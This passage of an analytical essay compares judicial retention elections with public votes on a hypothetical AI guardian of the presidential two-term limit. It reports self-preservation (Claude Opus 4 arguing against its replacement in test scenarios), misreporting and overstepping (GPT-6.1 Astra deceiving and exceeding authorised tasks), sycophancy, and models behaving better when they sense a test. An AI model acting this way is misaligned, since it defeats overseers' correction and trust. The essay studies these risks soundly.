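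Before 1987, by contrast, justices who faced retention votes were less likely to uphold death sentences than justices in either kind of contested election, as the reformers had hoped. Canes-Wrone and colleagues attribute the reversal to campaigns like the one that removed Rose Bird and two other justices in California in 1986. The rules had not changed, but opponents had shown that they could defeat a judge by campaigning against her rulings.

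The timing only loosely supports this. Among justices who face retention votes, the new pattern appears in the second half of 1987–2006, roughly a decade after Bird lost. Judges elsewhere may have started to worry about their own seats only after seeing several such campaigns, or something else may have changed in the meantime.

The same data cover states where legislators or governors decide whether a justice gets another term. Those justices became more likely to uphold death sentences as public support rose, at about the same rate as justices in partisan elections. Most of the votes by these justices came from Virginia and South Carolina, so the finding may not hold elsewhere. But it suggests that letting politicians decide instead of voters does not free judges from public opinion.

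### Sentences that lengthen as the vote approaches

Judges' rulings might correlate with public opinion even without electoral pressure, because judges may share their neighbours' views. Timing is stronger evidence of that pressure, because the public's views on crime do not depend on when a particular judge's term ends. If a judge becomes harsher as her own election approaches, the election is the likely reason.

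Pennsylvania's trial judges, like its justices, face retention votes every ten years. Huber and Gordon's *Accountability and Coercion* (2004) examined 22,095 Pennsylvania criminal cases from the 1990s and found that judges gave longer sentences as their retention votes approached. It attributes at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of about 30 to 45 days per case.

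Their explanation begins with how little voters know. A single publicised case can decide what they think of a judge, and they are more likely to notice a sentence that is too short than one that is too long, because a released offender who commits another crime makes the news and a prisoner who serves two unnecessary years usually doesn't. A judge who wants to avoid trouble should therefore err towards severity, even if most voters would dislike excessive punishment if they saw it. In Maskin and Tirole's terms, voters get feedback about only one kind of mistake.

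Other researchers have found similar cycles in Washington and Kansas, though Lim and colleagues found none in their 2015 study of sentencing. The death penalty data are weak evidence of the same pattern as in Pennsylvania. Justices were about 3 percentage points more likely to uphold a sentence in the two years before they had to seek another term.

Some judges don't adjust their rulings to voters' views. *Electoral Connection in Court* (2023) reports that trial judges whose districts became more conservative kept sentencing as before and won re-election less often. Elections still changed sentencing in those districts, but by replacing judges. This is the weak-motive case of the model, in which officials follow their own views and voters choose which officials to keep.

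### Cases that voters never hear about

Abortion and death penalty cases are a small part of state supreme courts' work. *Judicial Elections, Public Opinion, and Decisions on Lower-Salience Issues* (Canes-Wrone, Clark and Semet, 2018) examined environmental law, which seldom comes up in judicial campaigns, using more than 5,000 justices' votes in nearly 1,000 cases from 40 state supreme courts between 1990 and 2014. Public opinion on the environment had no significant effect on those votes, whether the justices faced partisan, nonpartisan or retention elections or no election at all.

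The link between public opinion and justices' votes changed after someone attacked a justice on television. The researchers went through judicial campaign advertisements from 2000 onwards and found only 14 campaigns that mentioned the environment, six of which criticised a sitting justice's decisions. In Michigan in 2010, for instance, the state Democratic Party accused Justice Bob Young of protecting polluters. In the years after such an attack, a ten-point rise in public support for environmental protection went with an increase of 18 or 19 points in the chance that a justice in that state voted for it.

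Advertisements that mentioned the environment without attacking a decision had no clear effect. The researchers also reran the analysis as if each attack had aired five years earlier, to check that the attacks had not simply followed a rise in public interest. The effect was then smaller and no longer statistically significant. But the estimates are based on only six campaigns, so they could easily be too high or too low.

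All the attack advertisements ran in states with contested elections, so whether justices in retention states would react the same way is unknown. Retention elections did have one advantage that the reformers wanted, which was that interested donors rarely gave to justices. Environmental groups and the relevant businesses had given money to the justice in fewer than 1 percent of the votes cast by justices in retention states. Such contributions were common in states with contested elections, where justices tended to vote the way their donors would have liked.

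On this evidence, a judge who faces a retention vote can decide most cases without thinking about the public, which is good for litigants in ordinary disputes. The evidence is less reassuring about whether courts will protect people against the majority, because cases that require a court to defend an unpopular group or enforce an unpopular limit often make good campaign advertisements.

### Findings that point the other way

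Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Eric Posner measured independence by how willing judges were to vote against their own party. Canes-Wrone and colleagues report that this 2010 study found no significant difference between appointed judges and those who faced retention or contested elections. That conflicts less with the abortion and death penalty results than it might seem, because a Democratic judge who upholds a death sentence to please voters is still independent of her party. The study also found that elected judges decided more cases, while appointed judges wrote better opinions.

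Sentencing in Kansas supports the reformers more directly. Some parts of the state elect trial judges in partisan contests, and others use retention elections. A 2007 study by Gordon and Huber found that judges in partisan contests sentenced more harshly. The lack of party labels in retention elections should have made the judges who face them the harsher group. The likely reason it didn't is that hardly anybody advertises against a local trial judge, while a contested race gives an opponent a reason to look through her record. Retention elections may therefore protect obscure judges better than contested elections do, but give prominent judges less protection.

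Elections don't always work against vulnerable groups. Maskin and Tirole cite research by Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne, who found that people file more employment discrimination claims in states where judges face re-election, and the fewest where judges serve for life. Besley and Payne think elected judges are more generous to workers who sue. These judges may still be pandering, since most voters are workers, but in this case pandering would favor the people who claim discrimination.

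Chris Bonneau and Melinda Gann Hall argue in their 2009 book *In Defense of Judicial Elections* that elections strengthen the link between citizens and courts. From their point of view, much of the evidence in this field shows elections holding judges accountable. If judges in a conservative state rule more conservatively because they expect to face its voters, someone who believes in electing judges may not see a problem. Bonneau and Hall's case is stronger for contested partisan races than for retention elections.

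### Pandering and legitimate responsiveness

A judge may follow the public for good reasons. Legislators often leave judges a range of possible sentences, and a judge may lawfully consider the community's view of a crime when choosing within that range. Some legal tests refer to community standards. Voters may also persuade a judge that she was mistaken. In all these cases the judge still makes the decision she believes is right, so she isn't pandering.

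The researchers could not see what judges believed, so they had to rely on indirect signs. A match between rulings and public opinion is the weakest sign, because shared values would also produce it. The evidence is stronger when the same judge rules differently under a new system, after an attack on television or as her own election approaches, because the law has not changed. The Pennsylvania sentences are the clearest case, since it is hard to see why a crime that deserved two years when the election was far away would deserve more because the judge was about to face voters.

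Even this does not prove that the later sentences were worse. A judge who had been too lenient for most of her term might have started to sentence properly only when the election was near, which is the kind of discipline elections are supposed to provide. To rule this out, researchers would need a measure of the right sentence that did not come from the judges or the polls. Huber and Gordon's argument about what voters notice gives some reason to doubt this explanation. If voters notice almost only the mistakes that are too lenient, an approaching election will push a judge towards severity whether or not she was too lenient before.

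The distinction is easier to draw in principle for constitutional limits. A judge who relaxes a constitutional limit because most people want her to has failed at the task, even if she sincerely respects the public. Public opinion can still be relevant where the constitutional text depends on it, but the date of a justice's retention election is never relevant.

Clear law also seems to limit how much the prospect of a vote sways judges. In 45 of the death penalty cases, the defendant's appeal rested entirely on a recent US Supreme Court ruling that had struck down part of the state's procedure. Justices were about 60 to 68 percentage points less likely to uphold the sentence in those cases, a far larger change than any researchers have traced to retention elections. Those appeals were unusually strong, and a justice could tell voters that the Supreme Court had left her no choice. Most equal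 protection disputes leave a judge much more discretion than the two-term limit on presidents would, so it would be much harder for her to tell voters that she had no choice.

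## What would be on the ballot if the guardian were an AI model

A retention ballot in Iowa or Kansas names one justice, who leaves the bench after a no vote while the court carries on. With an AI guardian, it is much less clear what voters would be removing. It could be one file of weights, a line of versions under the same name, the specification, the company that built the model, or the office itself, meaning the legal power to block.

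The table takes the guardian that enforces the two-term limit on presidents and shows how much the choice matters.

| On the ballot | What a no vote would end | What could come back |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | Use of that exact file | A slightly retrained file that decides every case the same way |
| A version line | Every version under that name | The developer's next model, under a new name |
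| The specification | Training on that text | A reworded text with the same meaning |
| The developer | The company's contract | The same model, licensed to a new contractor |
| The office | The automatic check on who may run | Nothing, unless legislators create it again |

The most precise option would be to name a file of weights on the ballot. Election officials could identify the file by its checksum, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if any number in the file does. But if voters retired that file, a developer could train the model slightly further and use the resulting file, which would have a new checksum, without violating the vote or changing anything voters cared about. A yes vote would not guarantee that the guardian kept ruling the same way, since its rulings also depend on its instructions and settings.

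Voters would find a version line easier to follow because they would know the guardian by name, but the developer decides what the name covers. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, traces how this worked with GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI updated the model without renaming it, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update because the answers were too flattering. That September, the company confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Voters who kept a guardian on those terms would be approving future versions that nobody had tested.

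A vote on the specification would come closer to what people argue about, which is the rules. But a model would keep working after voters rejected the specification behind its training, so the law would have to retire the model too. If the specification contained little more than an instruction to apply the Twenty-second Amendment, a vote against it would amount to a vote against the amendment.

Putting the developer on the ballot would at least make someone answerable. A company loses money when it loses a contract, and its managers can explain their decisions in public. But voters might punish it for something unrelated, such as the price of its other products, and few competitors may be able to take over.

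A vote on whether to keep the guardian's office would go much further than any retention election. When Iowans removed three justices, the supreme court kept its power of judicial review, which was not on the ballot. A no vote on the office would leave the two-term limit in the Constitution but return its enforcement to election officials and courts.

If the ballot referred only to "the guardian", whoever ran the system after the vote could interpret the result to suit themselves. For example, a developer who wanted to keep the contract would say that voters had rejected only one model file, while a president who wanted a third term would say that voters had abolished the office.

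### A retired guardian that comes back

Suppose the guardian of a two-term limit withholds confirmation that a popular president is eligible to run again, and 54 percent of voters choose to retire it. Officials remove it from every election office, and the developer trains a new model from scratch on the same specification. Before the new model goes into service, testers run both models on 1,000 eligibility cases, and the models agree on 998. When the president files again, the new guardian also withholds confirmation.

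Any guardian that did its job would block the filing, because the Constitution has not changed and the president is still ineligible. Many of the 54 percent would feel cheated, since they won the vote and the replacement model made the same ruling.

If voters wanted to change the ruling, the vote failed. But suppose the two cases the models disagree on involve vice presidents who took over partway through a term, and the old guardian got them wrong. Then the vote replaced a faulty system with a better one, which is what the designers of retention elections hoped would happen with judges.

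Removing a judge creates a real chance that the court will rule differently. *Varnum* survived the Iowa vote, but two of the three new justices later declined to join an opinion that relied on it. Retraining a model on an unchanged specification offers much less chance of a different result where the text is clear. That helps preserve constitutional limits, but it is frustrating for anyone who thinks a vote should change something. On a clause like equal protection, two models trained on the same text could easily disagree, so the successor would be more like a new justice.

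Legislators could try to prevent this by requiring the successor to behave differently from the guardian voters rejected. I doubt such a rule could work.

 

A model required to rule differently on the third term would have to break the amendment, and a general requirement to differ would force it to make mistakes. It would make more sense for the developer to correct whatever fault led to the vote, but a yes-or-no question doesn't record why people voted no. In Arizona in 2026, the left and the right opposed Judge Foster for different reasons, so even a conscientious developer facing similar opposition would not have known what to fix.

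The test result is also less reassuring than it looks, because testers can compare the two models only on cases they thought of, and the worst constitutional disputes tend to involve cases nobody anticipated.

### One vote on the whole institution

Staggered terms kept four of the Iowa Supreme Court's seven seats off the ballot in 2010, but a guardian that is a single model has no such protection. Running seven copies would not help, because they would agree with one another and a no vote would retire them all.

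On the other hand, the public needs a way to remove a faulty guardian more than it needs a way to remove a faulty justice. Six colleagues can outvote a justice who misreads the law, but a guardian that misreads the rule about vice presidents makes the same mistake in every election office in the country. Replacing the model corrects the mistake everywhere at once. This is a good argument for having some means of removal, but it doesn't show that a simple majority vote is the right one.

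### The gap and the successor

When a Kansas justice loses, six others keep the court working until the governor fills the seat. If a guardian stopped work on election night, nobody could check filings until a replacement was ready. A president who wanted a third term would only need that gap to last past the filing deadline.

A guardian that lost the vote could stay in service until its successor passed testing, much as a defeated Kansas justice stays in office until January. But then whoever ran the tests could postpone the retirement indefinitely. Human officials could instead take over temporarily, but they would face the same pressure that the guardian was supposed to withstand.

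The choice of successor matters even more. Maskin and Tirole assume that the replacement comes from the same pool as the dismissed official, which is reasonable for judges because a state's supply of qualified lawyers changes slowly. AI guardians have no comparable pool. The next guardian's character depends on who orders it and what text they train it on, so the chance that it is congruent could be close to zero if the president's allies are in charge, or higher than before if an independent commission is.

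Voters therefore need to consider the possible replacements as well as the current guardian. Suppose the current guardian gets 2 cases in 100 wrong, and its replacement is equally likely to get 1 or 6 wrong. The replacement has an even chance of being better, but the expected number of errors rises from 2 to 3.5, so a voter who knows nothing more should keep the current guardian. A voter who knew which replacement was coming could simply choose the model that makes fewer errors.

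If the guardian were an AI model, voters could know how its successor would rule. The developer could build the successor before the election, and independent testers could run both models on the same cases and publish the results. The ballot would then offer a choice between two named models with known records. But the results would include the successor's ruling on the third-term filing, and a majority could choose the successor for that ruling alone. Judicial retention elections avoid this danger because their ballots name no successor.

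It might be safer to decide in advance that the previous approved version would replace a retired model. Voters would know its record, and nobody could have built it for the current dispute. But its old faults would return, and they may be why it was replaced.

### Storing a retired model

This fallback is possible because an institution can store retired weights and restore them exactly, so a restored guardian would be the same file as before. Judges who return to the bench have changed in the meantime. Missouri's Paul Wilson, for example, lost his trial court seat and later returned to a different court, older and knowing what had happened to him.

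In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and low-cost step. Keeping old models running is expensive, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. Anthropic also said that it would interview models when it retires them and record any preferences they express, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

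Safety was part of Anthropic's reason for committing to preserve model weights. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence when faced with being taken offline, especially if its replacement did not share its values. It favoured ethical means, but turned to what Anthropic calls "concerning misaligned behaviors" when the scenario left no other option. A guardian facing replacement by a model that would allow a third term would be in a similar position. Anthropic thinks gentler retirement practices may reduce the risk, but its commitments include no test of whether preserving the weights does so.

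A company's promise to preserve a model's weights lasts only as long as the company. The AI blogger thezvi repeats this objection in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and suggests arranging for others to take over the weights if Anthropic closes. Custody would matter more for a guardian, because whoever held the only copy would decide whether it could ever return. A later government could also restart a guardian that voters had removed, unless the law required a vote for that as well. Deleting the weights would not rule out a return, since it is very hard to prove that no copy survives, and deletion would make a mistaken removal permanent.

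People can sometimes keep using a model after it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to it and that the company agreed to publish essays by the model. Anthropic has not promised to do this for every model. A law on guardians would have to define retirement more strictly, at least as the loss of all authority to block. A retired guardian might still be useful if it published how it would have ruled, because the public could compare its answers with its successor's.

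### GPT-4o

The closest real case to a public fight over retiring an AI model involved GPT-4o. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed it from ChatGPT, where it had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says this happened within 24 hours, while other accounts say it took days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

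On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people. A petition to save the model reportedly drew about 20,000 signatures, but OpenAI still retired it.

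The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could choose it. After August only paying subscribers could select it, and OpenAI did not say whether its total included free users. OpenAI also chose to measure daily use, which shows how many people picked the model but not how much they would mind losing it.

Some users minded a great deal when the model was replaced. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent of the posts expressed some attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. For one user, who had named the chatbot Rui, a successor that did the same job in a friendlier tone was no replacement: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

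Others objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", just over half also demanded rights or a say, compared with about 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. The sample of 31 is small, and Lai treats the result as suggestive.

Wu followed the protest for longer and found 61,846 original posts by the end of March 2026. In 46 percent of the posts that made a clear demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 percent they wanted continued access to GPT-4o. These shares are provisional because an AI model sorted the posts, and its accuracy has so far been checked only for the reasons people gave, on a sample of 200 posts.

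Both studies describe a small and very active group. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, and those Wu studied came from 6,270 accounts that averaged almost ten posts each. People who accepted the change, or never noticed it, had no reason to use the hashtag.

In August 2025 a vocal group got OpenAI to reverse its decision within days. By the following February, the people still using the model each day could not have won a general vote of ChatGPT's users. Even if nine in ten users had skipped the question, a group that made up 0.1 percent of all users would have cast only 1 percent of the votes. A ballot counts every vote equally, so it doesn't give extra weight to people who care intensely, as a protest does. A minority that relies on a guardian for protection could likewise succeed by protesting but still lose a keep-or-retire vote.

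Widespread attachment to the model could affect such a vote. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Many people used GPT-4o every day as a companion and assistant. But most voters would never deal with a guardian that checks presidential filings, and they would hear about it mainly when it blocked someone they liked.

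The episode is weak evidence about public control of a guardian for other reasons too. GPT-4o had no authority over anyone. Its users were customers in many countries, with no voter roll and no vote. OpenAI decided to remove the model, bring it back and remove it again, and never had to do what users wanted.

OpenAI also controlled which versions of GPT-4o survived. It kept the model available for the time being through its API, which lets outside programmers use its models, and some users tried to build their own substitutes from it. Four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Wu reports that the latest fixed version still on offer dates from November 2024, so people who wanted the later GPT-4o back could get only an older set of weights under the same name.

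### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because of its own test results. There had been no public campaign against the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in testing the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

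Before the public had used GPT-6.1, OpenAI's testers found that it gave false accounts of its own actions, so this was closer to a commission rejecting a nominee than to voters removing a judge. The case still suggests that tests can find some faults much better than elections can. Voters would struggle to notice this fault in a guardian, since its own accounts might be most of what they knew about it.

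But the public had to take the company's word for most of this. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify the evaluations. OpenAI built the model, tested it and decided what to disclose, whereas Arizona's judicial performance commission, for all its weaknesses, votes in public and does not employ the judges it reviews.

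Less than two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) leaves open whether this was a corrected GPT-6.1 or a separately trained model. OpenAI's safety report, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 performed much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well be much better than GPT-6.1, but the published comparison is with GPT-6, so outsiders cannot tell how much of GPT-6.1 remains in GPT-6.2.

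## How votes could influence an AI guardian, and how it could influence votes

Judges who pander do it to keep their jobs. An AI guardian might not want to keep its job, in which case a public vote on it would seem safer than a vote on a judge. In Maskin and Tirole's model, when officials care little about staying in office, an election can screen them without making them pander, though it can still harm minorities.

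### Pandering without ambition

An official may want to stay in office for reasons other than ambition. Maskin and Tirole's ratio divides the value of staying by the value of getting her way now. Staying is worth the perks of the job plus the chance to get her way again. If there are no perks and every case matters equally, the ratio is at most 1, and she has no reason to pander.

But cases differ in importance. Suppose a guardian values only its own correct rulings. This year it faces a minor dispute over a county candidate's paperwork, and next year it expects a president to file for a third term, which matters ten times as much. The ratio is now about 10. If ruling correctly on the paperwork would get the guardian retired, it does better by giving in to voters and staying in service for the bigger case. The model covers only two periods, but a file of weights could decide cases for decades,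 and those future rulings would give it more reason to stay.

Maskin and Tirole add that the ratio falls if an official also benefits when her successor decides as she would have. A guardian would therefore have little reason to give way if it expected a sound replacement, but a strong reason if it expected the president's allies to build the replacement.

This kind of pandering requires a guardian that plans how to stay in office. Public approval could also shape the rulings of a guardian with no goals at all, if the developer trained it to be popular, or if voters kept retiring the versions that made unpopular rulings and the developer copied the rest.

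### How approval could reach the rulings

A developer that earns money from a guardian has a strong motive to keep it in office, even if the model itself has none. The developer could poll the public on sample rulings and train the model to favor the popular ones. Its managers might sincerely describe this as making the guardian more responsive.

Selection by voters can be harder to notice because nobody has to intend it. Suppose 100 cities each run their own guardian. Eighty guardians are firm and block every unconstitutional measure, while 20 are lenient and block only half. Each term, every guardian faces one popular but unconstitutional measure. Voters retire 40 percent of the guardians that block the measure and none of those that let it through. The cities then replace each retired guardian with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

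In the first term, voters retire 32 firm guardians and 4 lenient ones. That leaves 48 firm and 16 lenient survivors. On average, three-quarters of the copies are therefore firm, so the next term starts with 75 firm guardians and 25 lenient ones.

| Votes held | Firm guardians out of 100 | Unconstitutional measures blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 90 percent |
| 1 | 75 | 88 percent |
| 5 | 49 | 74 percent |
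| 10 | 18 | 59 percent |

No guardian changed its behaviour, and none needed to know about the vote. Most of the decline in firm guardians comes from copying the survivors. If the cities instead drew replacements from the original mix of 80 firm and 20 lenient, their number would level off at about 67.

Selection through real elections would be slow, since ten votes would take sixty years on the Kansas schedule. A developer could do something similar much faster with simulated voters. El and Zou tried this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small open models, Llama and Qwen. Each model wrote competing campaign statements for real candidates, using their biographies. Twenty simulated voters, played by another AI model, chose the statement they preferred. The researchers then trained each model further, using only the winning statements.

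After this training, Llama beat its original version in 54 percent of contests and Qwen did so in 52 percent. El and Zou had told both models to stay truthful, but the share of statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1 to 6.4 percent for Llama and from 5.7 to 7.0 percent for Qwen. Both models also used more populist rhetoric. Although these are small changes in small models, and campaign statements are very different from constitutional rulings, training that rewarded only votes also made the models somewhat less honest.

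There is less evidence that a model would bend its rulings to stay in office. It could learn about the vote from news coverage in its training data or from the law that set up its office. Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement in a fictional scenario where it learned it would be replaced, which suggests that a model can act on such information. But bending a ruling years before a vote would take much more foresight.

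### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval changing a model's behaviour is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback entered the training. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own responses, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and agreement with its specification. Training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

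The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

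OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User approval misled OpenAI both in training the model and in deciding to release it. The model became sycophantic even though the company's written specification discouraged sycophancy the whole time. The same could happen to a guardian whose developer trained it on public approval, and a voter who read only the specification would not notice.

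The episode does not show how much the clicks contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, in what it called an early assessment, it said that several changes had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to explore "democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves by default. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps with flattery, because people may come to regret having believed it. It would help less with a guardian that gave way to the majority, since the majority might never regret the result.

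### Where sycophancy comes from, and how common it is

Keeping public approval out of training might not be enough. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. The tests checked whether a model repeats a user's opinions, avoids telling people they are in the wrong, or drops a correct answer when someone pushes back.

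Most of the sycophancy appeared before the developers trained the models on people's preferences between answers. After the previous stage, in which models learn from example answers, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One model's tendency to repeat users' opinions rose by almost 12 points after a later stage, which rewards answers that a computer can check.

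Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more to blame than users' preferences for making models too agreeable. Their results do not contradict OpenAI's account, because the models they studied received no live feedback from ChatGPT's users. But the results suggest that a guardian could be too agreeable before the public had voted on anything.

People also seem to reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other readers to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer they were not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases. In experiments, people rated sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality and trusted the model more, even though the answers made them less willing to repair a conflict.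 The version published in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

Newer figures are lower in some settings, though they measure something different. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. After Anthropic changed the training data, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. These figures come from Anthropic's own automatic classifier, but they suggest that a developer can reduce sycophancy.

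All such numbers depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's score changes substantially when the user asks a question instead of making a claim, and that the AI systems usually used for scoring have rarely been compared with human judgment. So supporters and opponents of a guardian could both run honest tests and publish opposite results.

### From chat to adjudication

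*Jagged Judges* (2026) points out that most of this research studies models as assistants. An assistant has one person to please, the user in the conversation. A guardian would hear from opposing parties, while the majority that might retire it would be outside the conversation. A sycophantic guardian might therefore side with whoever brought the case, popular or not. That would be a serious fault, but different from pandering to voters.

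Voters would also give a guardian much less feedback than users give ChatGPT. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, who can react to a single answer within seconds, while voters would give a guardian one yes or no every few years. A developer could not train a model on those votes alone and would need polls or simulated voters to predict what the public wanted.

*DLawBench* (2026) tested models in legal consultations and found that they can adopt a client's version of events and build a legal argument on it. This error is harder to spot than simple agreement because the result looks professional. A guardian could make the same mistake if only the president's lawyers described a disputed third-term filing.

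A developer cannot solve this by making the model stubborn. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a judge is bad if she never changes her mind or always agrees with the last argument she heard. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which suppressing sycophancy made models worse at responding to real evidence. It also cites a finding that step-by-step reasoning reduces sycophancy in final decisions but can hide the remaining sycophancy behind flawed justifications. A guardian's written opinion might therefore look sound even when sycophancy had influenced the result.

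Clear rules should reduce the danger, as they seem to with judges, because they are hard to bend to please someone. A guardian enforcing a two-term limit, for example, could not easily miscount a president's terms to allow a third.

### Trying out a guardian before the vote

Voters could give a guardian hypothetical cases and see how it ruled. Judges normally refuse to say how they would decide a case that may come before them, because answering would commit them before they had heard either side. A guardian's answers need not bind it, and testers could ask it thousands of questions.

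Hypothetical cases could reveal bias that a guardian's real record would not. Yang and colleagues used a set of tests that included 1,591 moral disputes, each told from both people's points of view. A model that says the narrator was not at fault both times is agreeing with whoever is speaking. Testers could do the same with a guardian by describing the same filing to it twice, once as the president's lawyers would and once as the president's opponents would. They could also change only the candidate's party or popularity and check that the ruling stays the same.

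But tests that affect an election resemble campaign promises. Maskin and Tirole argue that promises nobody has to keep are worthless, because candidates will say whatever helps them. Binding promises can be worse, because if candidates want office badly enough, they all pledge the popular action, and voters get the same result as if they had decided the matter themselves. If candidates pledge only what they believe in, voters can learn from the pledges, because with enough candidates, the action most of them pledge is probably the right one.

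A guardian's test answers would be more reliable than an ordinary promise, as long as officials deployed the exact model file that was tested, with the same settings. That gives the developer a reason to train it to give the answers voters want. Comparing several developers' models would help only if their errors were fairly independent, and companies that train on similar data may produce models with similar faults.

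Developers and outside researchers have reported that current models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they do. A citizen's question that begins "suppose a president files for a third term" is obviously hypothetical, whereas a real filing would arrive through the election office's system, with signatures and a deadline.

Officials could make tests harder to recognise by mixing invented filings with real ones long before a vote. This should work well for detecting routine mistakes, such as misreading the rule about vice presidents. It would work less well for a third-term filing by a sitting president, because a guardian with access to the news would know whether the president had really filed.

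How much this matters depends on why the guardian is lenient. If training or selection for popularity made it lenient, it has no reason to hide its leniency, and ordinary tests should usually detect it. Tests are least reliable for a guardian that considers its own tenure when it rules, because a good test result would help it stay in service.

### A guardian that can argue with voters

A guardian could also influence the vote by defending itself. Kim's experiments suggest that people are more forgiving of an unpopular ruling when they know the judges sincerely believed the law was unconstitutional. Judges can rarely explain that to each voter, but an AI system could hold a separate conversation with anyone who asked.

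An AI guardian might be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a later version added a follow-up survey.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

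| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid preparation. Hackenburg and colleagues later let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

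The AI lost its entire lead over these coached debaters when the researchers limited its speed and length. It normally sent 294 words almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Without the limit, it made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at spotting false claims, as the share of claims that were false had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had lied.

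In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Conversations just before a keep-or-retire vote would therefore matter much more than conversations a year earlier.

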